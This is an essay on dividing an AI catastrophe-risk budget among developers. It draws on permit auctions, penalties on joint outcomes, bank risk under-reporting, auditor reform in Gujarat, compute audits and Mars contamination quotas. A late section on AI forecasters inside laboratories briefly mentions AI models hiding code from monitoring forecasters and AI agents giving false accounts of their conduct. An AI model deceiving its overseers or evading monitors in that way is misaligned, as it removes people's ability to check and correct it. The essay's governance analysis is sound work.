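If developers exaggerate their costs, the regulator issues more permits but also offers a higher price to buy them back, and nobody will sell a permit to another developer for less than the regulator pays. Understating costs also raises the price, because the regulator then issues too few permits. Developers that have to buy their permits want the lowest price, so each does best to report its costs truthfully if it expects the others to do so.

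If developers receive the permits free, they can profit from the buy-back. If they overstated their costs by 50%, they would sell about 25.7 permits back to the regulator for almost $1.6 billion. Their combined net cost, including precautions, would be about $790 million, compared with $1,440 million if they reported truthfully. Montero proves that with free permits, firms in Kwerel's scheme exaggerate as much as the rules allow.

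Selling the permits at auction doesn't reliably solve this, because large buyers can understate their demand to lower the price. In the example with three permits, suppose everyone paid the highest losing bid, $50 million. B would pay $100 million for two permits and gain $50 million. If B hid the value of its second permit, the price would fall to $30 million, and B would buy one permit and gain $60 million. If firms expect a low auction price, they also have a reason under Kwerel's scheme to exaggerate, buy many permits and sell them back.

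Montero's solution is to return part of each firm's payment. Firms submit sealed bids stating how many permits they would buy at every price, and don't need to know anything about one another. The regulator sets a price at which all the permits sell, then gives each firm a rebate so that its final payment equals the loss its permits cause to rival bidders and the public. This is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves principle again, so truthful bidding is best whatever the others do.

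For a fixed supply of 30 permits and the developers' true costs, the calculation gives:

| Developer | Permits | Payment at $48 million each ($ million) | Rebate ($ million) | Final payment ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 288 | 18 | 270 |
| B | 10 | 480 | 67 | 413 |
| C | 14 | 672 | 131 | 541 |

C gets the largest rebate because it has the most influence on the price. Without C, permits would cost about $29 million each, while without A they would cost $42 million. In Montero's own example, where all firms are identical, the rebate is 10% with three firms, 2.6% with ten and less than 0.3% with a hundred.

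One advantage of the auction for a risk budget is that it works when the total is fixed in advance. The reports in Kwerel's scheme help a regulator choose the total, which is no use if the regulator has already set it at 30 points. An earlier tax scheme by Partha Dasgupta, Peter Hammond and Eric Maskin can fail with a fixed total. If every firm reports that it has no clean-up costs, each gets an equal share and pays nothing, and no firm gains by changing its report.

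Montero also shows that collusion need not make the division of permits inefficient. The most profitable plan for a group of bidders is to combine their true demands in a single bid and divide the permits efficiently afterwards. But if all three developers did this with a fixed supply, they would face no rival bids and would get the 30 permits for free. The joint risk would be the same, and the public would lose about $1.2 billion in revenue.

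The regulator also can't return all the revenue to the developers without affecting their bids. Montero suggests basing each firm's refund on what the others would have paid if it hadn't taken part. With three similar firms, the refunds could add up to between 60% and 150% of the revenue, so a regulator that can't run a deficit would have to keep some of it.

### Penalties for a joint outcome

Kwerel's and Montero's schemes require the regulator to measure what each firm emits. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied groups in which only the joint result is visible. Each member knows how much effort it made, but nobody else does.

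Suppose each of three developers can spend $20 million on precautions that are worth $30 million to the public, and a government pays the group the total value of the precautions they take. If all three take precautions, they split $90 million equally. But a developer that skips them saves $20 million and loses only $10 million, its share of the $30 million drop in the group's payment.

No other way of dividing the full amount would work either. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes on Holmstrom's proof, explains why. If the total falls to $60 million, nobody knows who was careless, so every developer has to lose at least $20 million to be deterred. Their payments would have to fall by at least $60 million in all, but the total has fallen by only $30 million.

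The solution is to let the payments fall by more than the total does. The government could pay each developer $25 million if the total reaches $90 million and nothing if it doesn't. Each developer then gains $5 million by taking precautions as long as the others do. But a developer that expects another to be careless has no reason to spend money on precautions.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that whoever keeps the undistributed money gains from failure. In the example, that party would keep $15 million if everyone took precautions and $60 million if one developer didn't. An auditor paid this way would have a reason to hope for carelessness, or even to cause it.

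Rasmusen shows that a group can sometimes keep all the money among its members by using a lottery. If the result falls short, everyone pays a penalty except one randomly chosen member, who receives the whole pot. This can deter carelessness if members dislike risk enough or can afford large enough penalties. The rule would be awkward for dangerous technology because the careless developer might receive the pot.

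Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, a conference paper that appeared in a journal in 1988, applied the same idea to farms whose fertiliser and pesticides wash into a stream. The regulator can measure pollution in the stream but not what comes from each farm, and the weather affects the result. Each farm pays:

rate × (measured pollution − target), plus a fixed penalty if pollution exceeds the target

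If pollution is below the target, the first part is negative and the farm receives money. Karp calls the version without the fixed penalty an ambient tax. Farms report nothing, so they can't gain by lying. Each farm weighs the cost of its precautions against the expected change in its bill.

Suppose an AI regulator could measure joint risk, set a target of 30 points and charge each developer $48 million for every point above it. At 34 points, each would pay $192 million. If A removed one point, its bill would fall by $48 million, so it would keep taking precautions until removing another point would cost more than that. A would also get full credit for reducing its interaction with B, instead of the half it gets under the Shapley value.

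The payments do not match the harm. At 34 points, each of the three developers would pay for all 4 excess points, so together they would pay for 12. At 26 points, the regulator would owe each of them $192 million. Using only fixed penalties would avoid such subsidies, but a careful developer would still pay for the others' failures. To set the right rates, the regulator would also need to know what precautions cost, how much harm the pollution does and how each party affects the total. Segerson's scheme avoids false reports partly by assuming that the regulator already has this information.

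### When the harm is a catastrophe

A regulator can't measure the chance of a catastrophe the way it can measure a stream every week, so Montero's auction gives a developer no reason to be honest about its risk. If C can pass off 14 points of risk as 7, it needs only seven permits, and the other developers can use the seven it leaves. The regulator's records would show 30 points when the true total was about 37. Developers could exceed the budget in this way even if every bid were honest about the cost of precautions.

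Even a truthful report is also limited to what the developer knows. A company knows what it spends on safety and which products it would have to withdraw, but it may know little more than the regulator about the chance that its model will cause a disaster.

The regulator could wait for a catastrophe and then fine those responsible. This avoids estimating the risk in advance, but the fine has to be enormous because the event is unlikely. By the calculation used for the charge on risk in the trading example, a fine would have to be $480 billion to have the same effect as a charge of $48 million per point.

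Rasmusen's model limits what each member can lose. A company's worth similarly limits the fine it can pay, as well as its liability for leaving an agreement. If each developer is worth $20 billion, the threat of a fine amounts to only $2 million per point. In the trading example, A would remove half a point and B and C one point each, leaving 87.5 of the original 90 points. Raising the official fine from $20 billion to $480 billion would not change these reductions.

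After a large enough catastrophe, there may be no court to impose the fine and nobody to collect it. The threat of a fine then adds nothing to the threat of the disaster itself. The regulator could instead charge developers each year for their estimated risk, before any disaster, but that would give them a reason to understate it.

Fines for false reports are more practical because the regulator can impose them before anything goes wrong. Suppose a developer gains $48 million by hiding one point, and an audit has a 20% chance of catching it. A fine of $240 million would cancel the expected gain, and a company worth $20 billion could pay it. If the chance were 0.1%, the fine would have to be $48 billion, which the company could not pay.

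## Auditing the risk reports

A fine for false reports works only if an audit can detect them, and a regulator can't detect them by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. If the joint risk is 0.3% a year, there is a 95% chance of going 17 years without a catastrophe. To rule out a risk that high with 95% confidence, the regulator would need about 1,000 such years, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Ruling out a 10-point risk (0.1% a year) from a single developer would take about 3,000 years.

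Ten years without an incident hardly helps to distinguish a 30-point risk from a 90-point one. Developers also replace their models often, so most of a ten-year record would concern systems no longer in use.

### Paying forecasters for accuracy

A scoring rule pays or charges forecasters according to how close they came to what happened. A common one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Forecasters who believe the probability is p do best by reporting p, and reporting q instead raises their expected score by:

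(q − p)²

This gives developers a strong incentive to report honestly when events are common, but a weak one when they are rare. Suppose the regulator charges each developer $1 million multiplied by its score. A developer that believes an event has a 60% chance but reports 20% expects to pay $160,000 more than if it had reported honestly. If it believes the chance is 0.9% and reports 0.3%, it understates the risk by the same factor of three but expects to pay only $36 more.

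A logarithmic score penalizes errors about rare events more heavily than the Brier score does. On the same scale, the second lie would cost an expected $3,900. Under either rule, though, the developer gains from the lie in every year without a catastrophe, by $72 with the Brier score and about $6,000 with the logarithmic one, and loses money only if a catastrophe happens. In the trading example, hiding one point was worth $48 million a year. To cancel that gain with a Brier score, the regulator would have to raise the $1 million to $4.8 quadrillion.

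Scoring rules are more useful for choosing forecasters who have no stake in the answer. If a forecaster gives a 0.3% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events and the true chance is 0.9%, about nine will happen instead of three, a noticeable difference. But this tests general skill, and a company could forecast 999 other events accurately and still lie about the one that determines its share of the budget.

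### How banks understated their risk

Banks also report their own risk to regulators, and some of these reports can be checked because the events they predict happen often enough. Large banks use their own models to estimate how much their trading could lose in a day, and regulators use the estimates to decide how much capital the banks must hold. Losses should exceed the usual estimate on one trading day in 100, or about 0.63 times a quarter.

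Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted how often this happened at 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. The quarterly average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, though the average over all 497 quarterly observations was 0.54, which looks consistent with honest reporting.

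A crisis can cause unexpected losses even at an honest bank, so the researchers adjusted for each bank's usual record and for market conditions in each quarter. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, its losses exceeded its estimate 1.17 more times in the next quarter. Banks short of capital gain the most from understating their risk, because new capital is expensive for them to raise. The reports were least reliable when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed them, because the link between low capital and underestimated losses was stronger then.

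Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules to test whether those banks simply had worse models. Banks with up to four excess losses in a year avoid a penalty, while a fifth brings closer supervision and can raise their capital requirement. A bank that has already crossed the threshold has less to lose from further understatement. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many excess losses in the next quarter as banks just below, and it is hard to see why model quality would change so sharply at that point. The evidence is indirect, since nobody observed a bank choosing a false number, and the sample covers only large banks that published enough detail.

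The threshold also catches only some of the banks that understate their risk. A bank whose losses exceed its estimate on 2% of days, twice the permitted rate, has about a 44% chance of staying below the threshold, with four or fewer such days in a 250-day year. An honest bank has about an 11% chance of reaching the threshold, with five or more.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses a cleaner comparison from Germany. Rules introduced in 2007 let banks base their capital requirements on their own estimates of each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. Supervisors approved the banks' models one group of loans at a time. Two banks could therefore lend to the same company in the same year and both estimate its chance of default, while only one bank's estimate affected that bank's capital requirement.

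The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. For a typical borrower, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. If the banks had used actual default rates for all the loans under the new rules, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%. Yet they charged similar or higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the true risk.

The median estimate was 0.38% a year, about as small as the probabilities in a risk budget. Behn and colleagues could check such small numbers because banks lend to many companies and some default every year. The researchers acknowledge other possible explanations, but the understatement was greatest where banks had the most to gain from it.

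The understatement happened even though supervisors had approved every model in advance, which is discouraging for an AI regulator. It is also discouraging that an auditor looking for sudden revisions would have missed the problem, because the banks did not noticeably lower their estimates for existing borrowers when the new rules began to apply to them. The problem was worse among loans made after the reform.

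A bank can also understate its risk without falsifying anything. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with little capital tend to choose the less conservative of the methods the rules allow. An AI regulator could prevent this by choosing the method itself, or by requiring developers to report the results of every method they tried. It should expect the least reliable reports from developers close to their limits. It could also look for decisions that reveal what a developer believes, as interest rates did in Germany. For example, a company that reports a low risk of theft but forbids most of its own staff to use a model may think the risk is higher than it reported.

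### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The best experimental evidence on auditing comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year. Plants chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, which suggests that some auditors skipped some measurements.

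Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, continued as before. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
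- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely.

The first two rows of the table show the share of readings for one air pollutant, particulates, that were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
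| Engineers' readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit, but the engineers' readings showed that 59% exceeded it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest firms.

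The plants also cut their emissions by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator had a record of punishing serious violations, sometimes by cutting off a plant's water and electricity, so polluters had reason to fear an accurate report.

The experiment shows that the four changes worked as a package, but not how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-randomized evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, for example, a plant could privately pay its assigned auditor for a good report.

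Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the state had still not introduced the on-site repeat measurements four years later. Officials gave no reason, though 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have contributed. The statewide system may therefore not work as well as the one in the experiment.

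An AI regulator could copy all four changes for anything a second auditor can measure again, such as a model's score on a dangerous-capability test. It would need several qualified assessors, since random assignment makes little difference if there is only one. It could not copy the repeat measurements for the risk itself, because a second assessor can only make another estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, not measure it the way a second engineer can sample the same chimney.

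### What outside assessors can see

In October 2026, News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported that California and dozens of countries wanted to make outside audits of AI mandatory.

Assessors now depend heavily on what companies agree to tell them. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) describes the limits on METR's assessment of the risk that AI escapes human control at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR's questions had to have an obvious connection to that risk, so it could not make open requests such as "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and companies could remove information at their discretion. For months, only a small group within METR could see and discuss everything.

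Cotra, who works at METR, writes that new considerations came up as soon as more people could discuss the material. Assessors who must justify every question in advance will tend to find only the dangers they already suspect. Cotra would prefer that researchers everywhere could see all AI research, as in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, but expects a more limited system based on outside audits. Cotra also hopes to place assessors more deeply inside companies.

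### Auditing computing power

Checking how companies use their chips is easier. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development needs this check, because a company could otherwise use unmonitored chips to break the rules. Auditors would have to confirm both that the chips they can see are doing what the company reports and that there are no others.

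Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how this could work:

1. The company records every job, including how many chip-hours it took, who started it and which data it used.
2. AI systems and staff sort the jobs into research that makes models more capable and everything else. Research that improves both safety and capability counts as capability research.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of a random sample of the projects that it classed as unrelated to capability.
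4. An independent auditor checks the report.

In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research takes 66% of a company's computing power at first and 20% after a slowdown, with most of the difference going to customers. They think a company that is trying to cheat could defeat the basic method, but they estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

In a blog post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) discuss a 15% cap on capability research. If the 6% is a share of all the company's computing power, a company at that cap could really be using 21%, two-fifths more than the rule allows. They write that they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

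Even so, a 6% error is small next to the disagreements about risk, because chip-hours are an input that auditors can count. Two auditors with complete records should reach similar totals, though they may disagree about whether a project counts as capability research. A risk estimate, by contrast, concerns events that may never happen. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it described, reported all the results and followed the agreed method, but cannot confirm that the correct estimate is 10 points rather than 30.

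An accurate figure for an input, such as computing power, doesn't measure the risk a company creates. Two companies could each spend 20% of their computing power on capability research and create very different amounts of danger. If the regulator uses risk estimates to set limits on activity, it can audit compliance with those limits fairly well, but a bad estimate would make the limits wrong.

Reliable meters are still valuable. J-PAL reports that regulators in the Gujarati city of Surat installed devices that send live readings of particulate emissions, then let some plants trade pollution permits. Those plants cut emissions by 20% to 30% compared with plants under the usual rules. Records of chip use are probably the closest equivalent an AI regulator could have.

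### Forecasting models inside laboratories

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes a more direct way to audit the risk estimate. A public agency or its contractor would build several forecasting systems from advanced AI models and let them read every leading laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would separately estimate the probability of specific disasters over periods from one month to a year, assuming the laboratory carried out its current plans. If the probability rose too high, the laboratory would have to pause until the forecast risk of resuming work had fallen for a fixed period.

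Each forecast would have to be as precise as a betting contract. In Abaluck's example, the question is whether an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, to the public by June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. The incident counts only if access to GPT-7 was necessary for it or contributed substantially to it.

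Because such disasters are rare, the agency would test the forecasting systems on more frequent events, such as release dates, the scores of unreleased models and minor security incidents. It would also check whether access to inside information makes the systems more accurate than prediction markets and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. Until the systems match superforecasters, Abaluck would use both.

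Models are getting better at forecasting. Abaluck found that the best models had better Brier scores in 2025–26 than in 2024 and were about as accurate as the median of public forecasts, but less accurate than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) put the best models close to superforecasters by September. These results come from ordinary public questions, so they don't show that a model can tell a 0.3% chance of catastrophe from a 0.9% chance.

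The forecasting systems would run in sealed environments to protect trade secrets. They would release only probabilities, and their reasoning would go only to the regulator. Laboratories would not know which models were assessing them, which should make collusion harder. Companies that hid important information could lose permission to train or release models, and their staff could face criminal charges. Abaluck doubts that anyone can entirely stop AI models from hiding code from the forecasters. AI agents have already given false accounts of their own conduct, as OpenAI reported in October 2026.

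The forecasts would need some changes before a regulator could use them to divide a budget. Adding up the companies' forecasts would count a disaster twice if two companies' products contributed substantially to it. Abaluck suggests that the headline figure might be the highest of the separate risks, but that is only a lower limit on the joint risk. It would be better to ask the systems for the joint risk as a separate question.

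### When honest assessors disagree

Assessors with no reason to lie can still reach very different estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute contrasts Dario Amodei's estimate of 25%, which it describes as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades, with experts' estimate of a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. Spread evenly over 25 years, these are about 114 and 8 points a year. With a budget of 30 points, the first estimate would require drastic cuts and the second none.

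A regulator therefore has to choose a rule for combining estimates before it sees them, or it will face pressure to pick the rule that gives the most convenient answer. Suppose three assessors estimate the joint risk at 10, 30 and 300 points. The table shows the result under four rules, and what happens if one assessor changes its estimate:

| Rule | Original estimates | Lowest falls from 10 to 1 | Highest rises from 300 to 600 |
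|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 113 | 110 | 213 |
| Median | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Geometric mean | 45 | 21 | 56 |
| Highest estimate | 300 | 300 | 600 |

The geometric mean multiplies the three estimates and takes the cube root. Forecasters often use it or something similar for probabilities that differ by large factors, but one assessor who is too friendly to the industry could bring this result below the 30-point budget. A single assessor has less influence on the median, but it would stay at 30 even if the most worried assessor had found good evidence of a 3,000-point risk. If the highest estimate is used, one pessimistic assessor can close the industry.

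The mean has the best justification if the regulator considers each assessor equally likely to be right. The chance of a catastrophe is then the average of 10, 30 and 300 points, or about 113. Mean shares also add up to the mean total, but median shares may not add up to the median total. If three assessors divide the risk between two developers as 10 and 50 points, 20 and 10, and 60 and 20, the median total is 60 but each developer's median share is 20, which leaves 20 points unassigned.

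One extreme estimate can dominate the mean, so the regulator should find out where the assessors disagree before averaging. If the 300-point estimate includes a harm pathway that the other two assessors missed, they should add it to their estimates. If it counts the same attack twice, the assessor who made it should correct it. Assessors should submit their first estimates separately, so that nobody copies a colleague, and then explain any changes they make after comparing evidence.

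## How the risk of contaminating Mars was divided among nations

Nations once divided an agreed probability of contaminating Mars among themselves, and they too relied on estimates that nobody could check against events. In the 1960s scientists worried that microbes carried on spacecraft would grow on Mars and mask or destroy any life already there. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), part of the International Council of Scientific Unions, limited the chance of such contamination to one in 1,000 over a set period of exploration. The United States, the Soviet Union and other nations each received a share of this limit and divided it among their own missions.

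### The total and its date

COSPAR's first limits, agreed in Florence in 1964, applied to each spacecraft separately. According to the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006), the chance that a lander carried even one living organism had to be below 1 in 10,000. The chance that an unsterilised flyby or orbiter would accidentally hit the planet could be at most 3 in 100,000. In 1969 COSPAR stated an overall limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance that a planet would be contaminated during a period ending in 1988.

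Histories differ on when the limit on total risk began. *Planetary Quarantine* (Hall) dates it to 1964, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models* (Harrison and North, 1973) dates it to 1966. *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy* (Tennen) attributes a tenfold reduction in the limit to the 1969 decision, while *The Scientific/Legal Implications of Planetary Protection and Exobiology* (Sterns, 1999) dates a tenfold reduction to 1978.

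Much of the confusion comes from comparing limits on different events. The 1964 limit of 1 in 10,000 was on the chance of an organism being aboard one lander. That organism would still have to escape, survive and grow before it contaminated anything. The 1969 limit was on the chance of contamination by all missions combined, and it was higher, so it was not a tenfold cut. Sterns's date doesn't fit either, since the National Research Council reports that the 1978 revision kept the total at 1 in 1,000.

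The earlier dates have some basis. The 1964 limits were already calculated to give a 99.9% chance of finishing the biological experiments before contamination (Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, 1967, *Contamination of Mars*). In May 1966, NASA, the US space agency, submitted a position paper to COSPAR with a limit for 100 missions combined (Schalkowsky, 1966, *Estimation of Planetary Contamination Probabilities*). COSPAR's 1969 resolution therefore probably formalised a total that planners had used for several years.

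The 1964 figures came from a study group of nine scientists, four of them American. Each member present gave a best estimate for every number in the calculation, and the group discussed the results until it settled on a limit. The only Soviet member was ill and did not attend, so the Soviet Union, one of the two countries sending spacecraft to other planets, did not contribute to the estimates. Soviet representatives did take part in the COSPAR council that approved the recommendations.

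### The national shares

The National Research Council, Tennen and Sterns each describe the national shares in a single sentence, without giving figures or explaining how COSPAR chose them. So although the case is good evidence that nations can work under such a division, it provides little evidence about which claims rule they would accept.

More is known about how the United States divided its share. Harrison and North describe a planetary quarantine officer at NASA who set a maximum probability of contamination for each planned mission. Contractors then chose engineering measures to meet it. The officer needed a forecast of the number of flights, because more flights meant a smaller limit for each, but forecasts varied. *Relationship of Planetary Quarantine to Biological Search Strategy* (Levinthal, Lederberg and Sagan, 1968) reports that COSPAR's standard assumed as many as 60 missions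 might be necessary to settle whether Mars had life. NASA's 1966 paper counted 70 landers and 30 flybys.

An equal division among 100 missions would have allowed each a risk of 1 in 100,000. The limits in Hall's list were larger and unequal. Mariner Mars 4, a flyby, received 4.5 in 100,000. Each of the two Viking launches of 1975, which carried an orbiter and a lander, received 10 in 100,000, so together they had a fifth of the world's allowance for Mars.

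Even so, Hall writes that the method generally favoured flybys and orbiters over landers. A flyby could often meet its limit with reliable guidance, while a lander needed expensive decontamination. NASA apparently gave larger risk allowances to missions that could then avoid that expense. A market in risk permits would tend to do the same, but the quarantine officer could set the allowances directly because all the missions belonged to one agency.

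### Following one mission's share to each failure path

In 1967 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran planetary missions for NASA, worked out how to divide the limit on contamination risk for a single mission, Voyager 1973. This planned flight to Mars never took place and is unrelated to the later Voyager probes. One Saturn V rocket would have carried two planetary vehicles, each made up of an orbiter and a landing capsule. *The Voyager Planetary Quarantine Model* (Chamberlain, 1967) starts with three limits, one for the rocket and one for each vehicle, and divides each again.

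Chamberlain left the amounts blank because JPL had yet to set them. The amounts in this table are invented, and assume that the mission had the same limit as a Viking launch, 100 in a million:

| Source of contamination | Limit (chances in a million) |
|---|---|
| **Whole mission** | **100** |
| Launch vehicle | 20 |
| Planetary vehicle 1 | 40 |
| Planetary vehicle 2 | 40 |
| **Planetary vehicle 1, divided further** | **40** |
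| Vehicle hits Mars or sheds material before the capsule separates | 10 |
| Orbiter, after the capsule separates | 12 |
| Capsule | 15 |
| Causes not on the list | 3 |

Chamberlain then divides the orbiter's limit among an early crash, pieces from an explosion, and material such as exhaust gas that drifts down to the planet. Many paths to contamination require several things to go wrong. For example, the rocket's upper stage contaminates Mars only if it is on a collision course after releasing both vehicles, its braking rockets fail to divert it, and it carries a living organism. Engineers multiply these probabilities to estimate the risk of the path, then add the risks of all the paths, which is accurate enough for such small numbers. They can work down the same diagram to set limits and back up it to check whether the design meets them.

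One entry covers the risk that loose parts could fly off towards Mars when two stages of the rocket separate. Neither stage alone causes this risk, and Chamberlain assigns half of it to each, as the Shapley value does with an interaction between two parties.

Each main branch also includes a contingency for causes that nobody had identified, with an allocated limit but an estimated risk of zero. Chamberlain admits that this is a weak point, because one could argue that the probability of having overlooked an important path was greater than the tiny contingency allowance. In the invented table, JPL would have to believe that there were only 3 chances in a million of vehicle 1 contaminating Mars in a way its engineers hadn't thought of. It is hard to see what evidence could support that, and testing wouldn't help much, because Chamberlain expected tests at such small probabilities to be "hopelessly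 long and costly".

Chamberlain concludes that the model can't prove that a mission meets its limit but is still worth using. That seems right, because the diagram makes engineers search for failure paths and shows which known ones need the most work. An AI developer could use such a diagram the same way, but its regulator should not treat the total at the top as a measurement.

### The cost of sterilisation

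Sterilisation was expensive, and many engineers thought it made spacecraft less reliable. NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* describes what happened in the Ranger programme, which sent uncrewed probes to the Moon. Staff heated components to 125°C for 24 hours, close to the point at which electronics often failed. The project manager ranked sterilisation 14th among 16 competing requirements, with reliability first. Rangers 3, 4 and 5 all failed in 1962 after heat treatment, and many people blamed it for at least some of the failures. That November, NASA told JPL to stop using heat treatment on Ranger.

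NASA kept the requirement for planets, where contamination seemed more likely to spread, but pressure to relax it continued. Steg and Cornell's *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars* compared the expected loss from contamination with the loss from failing to collect data, and suggested that the rules might be too strict.

### What anyone knew about Soviet missions

Strict American rules could not keep the world's total risk of contaminating Mars within one in 1,000 if Soviet missions alone exceeded that limit. The Soviet Union's Venus 3, launched in November 1965, was supposed to deliver a capsule to the surface of Venus. The spacecraft failed and reportedly hit the planet. Soviet officials said afterwards that they had sterilised the capsule, but they gave no figures, and some people in the West doubted the claim.

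Schalkowsky tried to estimate the contamination risk for NASA. In the worst case, the unsterilised spacecraft and a recontaminated capsule had both entered the atmosphere. With a 1% chance that organisms would escape alive and a 10% chance that they would grow, the risk came to 1.5 in 1,000. That one flight would have used up the allowance for all 100 missions to Venus. If only the capsule had entered, the flight would have been within the limit, but 100 such flights together would have exceeded it.

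These were rough guesses, because Schalkowsky had little basis for the growth figure and had to assume what precautions Soviet engineers had taken. Even in the worst case, the chance that Venus was uncontaminated was more than 99.8%.

For Mars, the uncertainty was about Zond 2, a Soviet probe that may have hit the planet. Hall later wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union both had quarantine programmes and tried to meet COSPAR's objectives, but this does not show whether Soviet flights stayed within a limit. COSPAR had divided the risk but had no way to audit the Soviet Union, one of the two main parties.

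### Should the United States have relaxed its standard?

Murray, Davies and Eckman argued in *Planetary Contamination II* (1967) that American policy had to take Soviet practice into account. Spending on sterilisation could limit how much American flights added to the probability of contamination, but it could not reduce that probability below the level Soviet flights had already created. They proposed estimating how many living organisms Soviet missions had delivered and would deliver in the next decade or so, then limiting the American contribution to a fixed fraction of that number. They also wanted the United States to press the Soviet Union for details of Zond 2 and Venus 3. If it refused, they saw no logical alternative to allowing American engineers more freedom, including cheaper methods of sterilisation.

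Sagan and colleagues replied that one person throwing a lighted match into a dry forest does not entitle the next person to throw in more, because the first match may go out, and particularly not when the next person is looking for the driest spots. American landers would be looking for warm, wet places on Mars, where microbes were most likely to grow, while a probe that crashed by accident would probably land somewhere less favourable.

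They also thought that basing a quota on the number of Soviet microbes showed a misunderstanding of the purpose of quarantine, because a single organism could be enough to infect the planet. They calculated that one microbe reproducing only once a month could, in less than ten years, fill the Martian soil as densely as microbes fill the Earth's, if nothing else limited its growth.

Suppose Soviet flights create a 10 in 1,000 risk of contaminating Mars, and stricter sterilisation would cut the American risk from 1 in 1,000 to 0.1 in 1,000. The total risk falls from about 11 in 1,000 to about 10.1, a reduction of only 8%, which is why Murray and colleagues considered the expense pointless. But the reduction is still about 0.9 in 1,000, almost exactly what it would be without any Soviet launches. Sagan and colleagues accepted that Soviet contamination would make American precautions less valuable,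 but only in proportion to the chance that it had already happened, so a 1% chance would leave the precautions with 99% of their value.

Sagan and colleagues had the better argument on this point. Soviet flights may well have pushed the total risk of contaminating Mars above the ceiling, but further restraint was still useful unless Mars had almost certainly been contaminated already. The same reasoning applies to AI companies that want to relax their safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones, except where the two companies' risks overlap.

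The two sides also disagreed about how the Soviet Union would respond to American policy. Sagan and colleagues thought Soviet scientists would take quarantine more seriously if the American programme was credible, and less seriously if the United States matched Soviet practice. They suggested sharing decontamination methods and even giving the Soviet Union batteries that could withstand sterilisation. Neither side had much evidence for its prediction, but sharing the technology would have reduced the risk whether or not Soviet attitudes changed.

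### How a new estimate eased the rules

NASA estimated the contamination risk from a lander by multiplying the number of organisms on board by the chance that each one would survive the journey, get out of the spacecraft and grow on Mars. Engineers could reduce the number of organisms and run experiments on survival and release. But the chance of growth depended on conditions on Mars that nobody understood well. Estimates of it between 1964 and 1978 varied by a factor of up to ten billion, according to the National Research Council.

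In 1970, scientists advising NASA recommended a value of 1 in 10,000 per organism. In 1978, after the Viking landers had sent back data, a National Research Council committee recommended less than 1 in 10 billion for the surface away from the poles, with higher values below ground and at the polar caps.

The effect was enormous. Viking's rules allowed 300,000 spores, a hardy form of bacteria, on a lander before heat treatment, and the treatment was supposed to leave about 30. The table shows how many of them would be expected to grow if, to be cautious, every spore survived the trip and escaped:

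| Chance of growth per spore | 300,000 spores (no heat treatment) | 30 spores (after heat treatment) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (1970) | 30 | 0.003 |
| 1 in 10 billion (1978) | 0.00003 | 0.000000003 |

Viking's limit was a 0.0001 probability of contaminating Mars. Under the 1970 value for the probability that a microbe would grow there, even a heat-treated lander would meet the limit only if fewer than one spore in thirty survived and escaped. Under the 1978 value, a lander with no heat treatment would meet it easily, although the total allowed risk, the mission's share of it and the spacecraft had not changed.

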